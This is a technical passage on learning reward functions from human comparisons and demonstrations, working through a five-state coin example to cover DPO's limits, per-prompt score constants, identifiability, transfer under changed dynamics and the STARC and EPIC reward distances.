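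The formula for token scores also relies on deterministic transitions. Rafailov and colleagues suggest using DPO for agents that browse the web, where the next state depends on what a website returns. In the coin example, the agent writes only "risk", so its tokens have the same total score whether it wins or loses. That score cannot fit both the log-odds of 3 for win over safe and the log-odds of −5 for loss over safe. The best fit matches the average rate at which raters prefer the risky trajectory, 0.480. With λ = 1 and a reference policy that chooses evenly, DPO would then pick "risk" 48% of the time, whereas the best policy for the same objective picks it 27% of the time.

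### Comparing scores across prompts

The constants f(x) are harmless for many purposes. They don't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest. They add the same amount, the average of f(x) over prompts, to every policy's penalised training objective. They also cancel when we compare two language models by their average scores on the same prompts. However, they can make reinforcement learning noisier, and Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier researchers normalised rewards to reduce this variance.

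The constants do matter when someone keeps all answers that score above a single threshold, or compares average scores on mathematics prompts with those on general chat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

In practice, the constants are far from random. If they were arbitrary, a language model's average score on a prompt could not be predicted from the prompt alone. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and scored them with reward models trained on comparisons. With one of the reward models, a simple linear predictor using only the prompt explained 46–59% of the variation in average score across new prompts, depending on the language model.

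Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that training on many prompts, with few answers to each, may push the network towards a single scale. Refusals to answer may also score low on every prompt. But a constant that is predictable from the prompt may still be wrong. For example, a reward model could add a point for every mention of cooking in the prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether the constants carry information about quality. They took 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. Across six reward models, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which preserves the ranking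 within every prompt. When they selected answers by these adjusted scores, the average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

The models trained on comparisons lost more on average, which is surprising because their training objective does not determine f(x). The three models trained on comparisons lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33, while the three trained on numerical ratings lost 0.07, 0.13 and 0.15. The constants that networks end up with evidently contain useful information about which prompts have better answers.

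Reward-model scores also vary between prompts in a way that people's ratings don't. In a second data set, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34–64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores. Score thresholds also transferred poorly to HelpSteer2. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in half of the first data set kept 26–35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46–60% in HelpSteer2. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain part of the increase.

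### Data that determine the constants

Numerical ratings can determine f(x), because a model trained to match them cannot shift all the scores for a prompt without increasing its error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two model sizes, adding the target raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.118. The model trained without the target ranked slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), so the usual test of reward models would have favoured it even though it selected worse answers.

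*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead infers users' satisfaction from their follow-up messages. On 948 held-out conversations, its model separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than several conventional reward models, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source and procedure as its training labels. In the *Poolwise* experiment, the answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other models.

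Another option is to compare answers to different prompts. If raters have already compared the answers within each prompt, one such comparison for each additional prompt is in principle enough to link all the prompts. Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. In their experiments, pairs from different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar.

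It is less clear whether human raters can make such comparisons meaningfully. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that the comparisons make sense if people judge all answers on one common scale. A rater may instead judge how well each answer serves its own prompt, which resembles the regret model. In the example, a rater who compares rewards prefers "risk, win" to the answer to B with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.982. A rater who compares regret chooses each answer half the time, because each is the best possible answer to its prompt, and these choices add no constraint on f(x).

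## What comparisons reveal beyond the optimal policy, and what that means for learning

The unknown constant in each prompt's scores does not affect which answer to that prompt is best. In other environments, comparisons determine more about the reward than is needed to find the optimal policy. In the five-state environment, they determine three numbers, but the choice between "safe" and "risk" depends only on the sign of one of them. Whether the rest is worth learning depends on how hard it is to learn and where the learned reward will be used.

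### Ordering data sources by what they leave open

Skalse and colleagues order data sources by which reward functions they fail to distinguish. Source X is no more ambiguous than source Y if any two reward functions that give the same X data also give the same Y data. This holds whenever one could compute the Y data from the X data without knowing the reward. For example, one can compute Boltzmann choice probabilities from returns, so numerical returns are no more ambiguous than Boltzmann comparisons.

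The same test applies to uses of a reward function. The set of optimal policies is also computed from the reward, so a data source is enough to find that set if and only if reward functions that give the same data also have the same optimal policies.

In the five-state environment, the sources fix these amounts of information about the six rewards:

| Data | Numbers fixed |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of all fragments | 6 |
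| Q-function of a known policy | 5 |
| Numerical returns of full trajectories | 4 |
| Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories | 3 |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | 1 |
| Optimal policy | None, only the sign of the advantage |

A source that fixes more numbers is not always higher in the order. The Q-function fixes five numbers but leaves open how the reward for "risk" is split between W and L, which comparisons of full trajectories do fix. Each source fixes something the other does not, so the order is only partial.

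An optimal policy leaves the most open. R′ has the same optimal actions as R exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R′(s,a,S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R. (Ψ is then the optimal value function of R′.) In the example this only requires "safe" to be worth more than "risk" on average. Even that much relies on the assumption that the observed policy uses every optimal action. Without it, the all-zero reward function would fit any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

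The order compares data sources only by their ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues warn that a source may be less ambiguous because its assumptions are less realistic. At the extreme, asking a person to write down the reward function leaves no ambiguity, but people turn to reward learning because they cannot write one down.

The three numbers that comparisons of full trajectories fix in the example can be chosen as follows:

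- the advantage of "risk", which is −1
- the gap between win and loss, which is 8
- the worth of starting in A rather than B, which is 1

The four returns follow from these, up to a constant. If B is worth 0, then safe is worth 1, "risk" averages 0, win is worth 4 and loss is worth −4. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals only the advantage. No policy in this environment can use the gap or the worth of the start, because the agent cannot influence the coin or choose where it starts.

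### Why the ranking of policies survives

Comparisons determine the order of all policies, not just the optimal one. Suppose R and R′ give the same choice probabilities at a known β. Then every trajectory's return is lower under R′ than under R by the same constant k. A policy's expected return is an average over the trajectories it produces, so it also falls by k. The order of the policies and the differences between their expected returns are therefore the same under both reward functions. If β is unknown, the differences can change by a common positive factor, but the order stays the same.

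The whole ranking matters when a training algorithm may stop before it reaches the optimum. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and −5 under one reward function and 1, −5 and 0 under another. The first action is best under both, but an agent that chooses the second gets 0 under one and −5 under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that, if every action is available in every state, optimal policies do not determine the ranking in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

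Ranking policies by expected return requires much less information than comparisons provide. As mentioned earlier, the ranking stays the same under any combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive linear scaling. A policy's occupancy measure lists the expected discounted number of times that the policy makes each transition. The policy's expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its transition. The ranking therefore depends only on how this sum varies over the set of all occupancy measures.

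In the earlier environment with 10 states, 4 actions in each and 2 outcomes per action, this set has 10 × 3 = 30 dimensions, because a policy has three free probabilities in each state. The ranking fixes 29 numbers, since it does not depend on the reward's scale. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations fix 30, and comparisons fix 70, which is 40 more. In the 10 × 10 grid with deterministic moves and one starting cell, comparisons and demonstrations fix the same 297 numbers. The numbers that comparisons fix beyond those fixed by demonstrations come entirely from random transitions and from having several starting states.

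### Unreachable states and combined data

Comparisons of full trajectories are always at least as informative as demonstrations if the demonstrations are recordings of episodes, but not necessarily if the learner knows the demonstrator's complete policy.

Suppose the five-state environment also had a state U that no episode reaches, with one action worth 2 and another worth 0. A complete Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1 picks the better action in U with probability 0.881, which reveals the difference of 2. Comparisons of full trajectories reveal nothing about U. They reveal the gap between win and loss, which the policy does not, so neither source is at least as informative as the other.

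Skalse and colleagues' theorems imply this exception. A complete Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and neither can change the difference between the two actions in U. Recorded demonstrations and comparisons of full trajectories also allow a mask of unreachable transitions, which can change that difference. Skalse and Abate avoid the issue by assuming that every state is reachable. The exception matters only if the agent later works in an environment where it can enter U.

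Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that when neither of two data sources is at least as informative as the other, using both always leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone. Some change to the reward leaves the first source's data the same but alters the second's, so the combined data rule out a change that the first source's data cannot. The same argument works with the sources swapped.

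For example, the Q-function and comparisons of full trajectories together determine all six rewards in the five-state environment, as an earlier section showed. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations would add no information to the comparisons here, because the comparisons already determine the advantage.

Demonstrations from a second environment can reveal part of the surplus. Let x and y be the returns of win and loss, each minus the return of safe. Watching a demonstrator with a fair coin gives

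0.5x + 0.5y = −1.

If the same person also demonstrates with a coin that leads to W with probability 0.9, the advantage of "risk" becomes 2.2, so

0.9x + 0.1y = 2.2.

The solution is x = 3 and y = −5, which gives the gap of 8 without any comparisons. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues recommend data from several environments.

### When the odds change

The second coin also shows why someone might want the surplus. Suppose a learner trains with the fair coin, and the agent then has to act where "risk" leads to W with probability 0.9:

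| Rewards for landing in W and L | Worth of "risk", fair coin | Worth of "risk", 0.9 coin | Best action with the 0.9 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 (true) | 0 | 3.2 | "Risk" |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | "Safe" |
| −125 and 125 | 0 | −100 | "Safe" |

All three reward functions give the same demonstrations with the fair coin. A learner that chose the second or third would pick "safe" with the new coin and give up 2.2 per episode that starts in A. One comparison between win and loss would have ruled both out.

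Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 4.2 that the problem arises for any reward function and any change in the dynamics. We can choose any target number for each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities changed, and a single redistribution under the old dynamics will give every such pair its target as its mean reward under the new dynamics. The proof uses two equations per pair, which require the outcomes' rewards to average to the old mean under the old probabilities and to the target under the new ones. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. In the example, rewards of x and −x keep the old mean of 0 and have a new mean of 0.8x, which equals any target for a suitable x.

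Skalse and Abate prove that if redistribution does not affect a data source, each of the source's equivalence classes contains reward functions that are as far apart as possible under the new dynamics, however slightly these differ from the old. This is a worst case, and it depends on allowing very large rewards. If W had probability 0.51, the new mean would be only 0.02x. Anyone who knew that no reward exceeds 10 in size could conclude that "risk" is worth at most 0.2 and that "safe" is still better. If W had probability 0.9, the same bound would allow "risk" to be worth anything from −8 to 8, so it would not show which option is better.

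Skalse and Abate also point out that their theorem no longer applies if rewards depend only on the state and action, because redistribution alone can then change nothing. But even these rewards may not transfer. Two of the reward functions from an earlier section are of this kind and differ only in the rewards for leaving W and L. They give identical demonstrations with the fair coin, but with the 0.9 coin "risk" is worth 3.2 under one and 0 under the other. Shaping followed by redistribution can therefore prevent transfer, as redistribution alone can for more general rewards.

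Comparisons of full trajectories avoid the problem as long as the new environment contains only transitions that were reachable in the old one. On those transitions, two reward functions that fit the comparisons differ only by potential shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies under any dynamics. The learned ranking therefore stays correct even if the new environment has different transition probabilities or initial states.

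Knowing how much better it is to start in A than in B can become useful in a similar way. Suppose a new environment lets the agent choose its starting state, with no reward or penalty for the choice itself. Comparisons show that A is better by 1, whereas demonstrations in the old environment are compatible with any difference between the two.

The gap between win and loss also matters to an agent that dislikes risk, because the mean return alone doesn't determine how much the return varies. With the 0.9 coin, the return of "risk" has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 2.4, where 8 is the gap. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean would score "risk" at 0.8 and choose "safe".

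Comparisons also let the learner infer returns without knowing the dynamics. A learner that uses demonstrations has to know what odds the demonstrator faced. Suppose the coin is fair but the learner believes that W has probability 0.9. From the observed advantage of −1, it concludes that 0.9 times the reward for W plus 0.1 times the reward for L is 0. Rewards of −1 for W and 9 for L satisfy this. With the fair coin, these rewards make "risk" worth 4, so the learner would wrongly choose it even in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

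### Where transfer still fails

Comparisons give no information about the rewards of transitions that were impossible or unreachable. If the floor in the new environment is slippery, "safe" might sometimes lead to L. No trajectory in the old environment contained that transition, so its reward could be anything. Comparing fragments would not help unless people also judged impossible ones. A learner therefore has to guess, for example by assuming that landing in L is equally bad whichever action led there.

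Changing when episodes end causes a less obvious failure. Suppose episodes now stop as soon as the agent reaches W. With the true rewards, win is still worth 4. But a potential of 10 at W gives rewards of 13 for landing there and −10 for leaving, which fit the old comparisons as well as the true rewards do. Because the episode stops at W, the agent gets the 13 but not the −10.

A new discount factor separates these reward functions too. Suppose the old γ was 0.9 and the new one is 0.8, and let the potential be φ at W and 0 elsewhere. The return of win becomes

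4 + 0.9φ − 0.8φ = 4 + 0.1φ,

and "risk" is worth 0.05φ on average. It beats "safe" whenever φ is above 20, although under the true rewards "safe" is still better by 1. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for data that cannot detect any potential shaping. With one starting state, comparisons of full trajectories belong to that group. Comparisons of fragments do not, because they determine the rewards themselves.

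### What the surplus costs

People's answers cost time and money, and with full trajectories many of them go towards the surplus. Suppose a learner in the five-state environment wants to estimate the advantage of "risk" with a standard error of 0.5, which is half the size of the advantage. With β = 1, the approximate number of answers it needs is:

| What people compare | Answers needed |
|---|---|
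| All six pairs of trajectories, equally often | 370 |
| Pairs of trajectories, chosen as well as possible | 210 |
| "Always safe" with "always risk", by expected return | 20 |

Comparing the policies directly is about ten times as efficient as comparing the best choice of trajectories. The two policies differ by 1, so the answers are mixed and informative. To get the same number from trajectories, the learner has to estimate differences of 3 and 5, where the answers are lopsided, and then average them. However, comparing policies requires the person to know the coin's odds, and the learner could not tell from the answers what to do with a different coin.

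A learner can't leave the surplus out of its model to save effort. If a reward model gives all risky trajectories the same score, as in the earlier case of DPO with a coin, it can only match the average rate at which people prefer them to the safe option, which is 48%. It therefore learns an advantage of about −0.08 instead of −1. To learn the correct advantage, the model must represent the difference between winning and losing, even if nobody uses that difference afterwards.

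Fitting error is also a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Consider two learned reward functions with these returns:

| | Safe | Win | Loss | B | Average excess loss | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | "Safe" |
| Learned function 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | "Safe" |
| Learned function 2 | 1 | 6.1 | −4 | 0 | 0.013 | "Risk" |

The excess loss is the usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, minus its lowest possible value, averaged over the six pairs. Function 1's excess loss is about forty times higher than Function 2's, but all its error is in the surplus, so it leads to the best policy. Function 2 predicts every choice to within about four percentage points but leads to the worst policy. Its only error is overvaluing win by 2.1, and the logistic curve is nearly flat there, so the error barely changes the probabilities.

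If every learned return is within ε of the true one, after removing a common constant, then so is every policy's expected return, and the policy that is best under the learned reward is at most 2ε worse than the true best. A low average loss does not guarantee errors this small. Returns can still be far off where one trajectory is almost always preferred to the other, or on trajectories that are rare in the data. An agent that optimises the learned reward may then seek out the trajectories with large errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2024 preprint by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

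The surplus helps even someone who only needs a ranking of policies, because it lets the learned ranking stay right despite some mistakes in the model of how people choose. By Lemma 15 of Skalse and Abate, the ranking is still right if people choose as the model predicts for some other reward function with the same ranking. A wrong β therefore leaves the ranking intact. So do choices based on regret, which look like choices based on returns under the optimal advantage function. But these mistakes make the surplus numbers wrong. If people judge by regret, the learner infers no gap between win and loss, and it will choose "safe" with the 0.9 coin as well. Transfer therefore depends on people really comparing returns, although the ranking in the original environment does not.

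### Distances that ignore the surplus

If fitting error can mislead, researchers need another way to measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one. Euclidean distance does not work. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes no decision but produces a function far from the original, while a function with tiny rewards is very close to its negative, which reverses every preference between policies.

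Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that ignore every difference with no effect on the ranking of policies. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by a standard representative, the same for all functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the representative by its size, unless it is zero, to remove the scale.
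3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to find a representative is to pick any policy π and compute

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)],

where Vπ is the value function of π under R. This is the advantage function of π, which neither shaping nor redistribution can change. If π always picks "safe" in A, the true rewards become −1 for "risk" and 0 for everything else. Function 1 has the same representative, so its distance from the truth is 0. Under function 2, "risk" is better than "safe" by 0.05. After rescaling, its representative is the exact opposite of the true one, and the distance is 1, the largest possible value on the scale that Skalse and Abate use.

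In larger environments the distance can also take values in between. Skalse and Abate prove that it then limits the possible damage from both sides. Let d be the distance between the true and the learned reward. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to the first costs at most

U × d × (true return of the best policy − true return of the worst),

where U depends on the environment but not on the reward functions. Conversely, there is always some switch that the learned reward approves and that costs at least L × d times the same range, for another positive constant L. Any other distance with both properties can differ from this one only by bounded factors.

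Ignoring the surplus is right only if the agent will use the reward in the environment for which one computed the distance. With the 0.9 coin, the verdicts are reversed:

| | Distance from the truth, fair coin | Distance from the truth, 0.9 coin |
|---|---|---|
| Learned function 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learned function 2 | 1 | 0 |

Function 1 no longer has a gap between the rewards for winning and losing, so maximizing it still leads to choosing "safe" when "risk" has become better. Function 2 exaggerates the value of winning, but this no longer affects the decision.

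EPIC, an older distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not depend on the dynamics. It removes shaping and scale but not redistribution, so it treats rewards of 4 and −4 as different from 0 and 0. That is useful if the odds may change, but EPIC also counts differences on impossible transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as they define it. Someone who knows roughly which environments the agent will face could instead compute a STARC distance for each and use the largest. Both functions in the table would then score 1, which is the correct warning if the agent may face either coin.

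Removing the scale can be a mistake too. Every STARC distance between a reward function and the same function halved is 0, but in an earlier example, halving the rewards made an agent switch to "risk" once a designer subtracted an energy cost from the reward for "safe".
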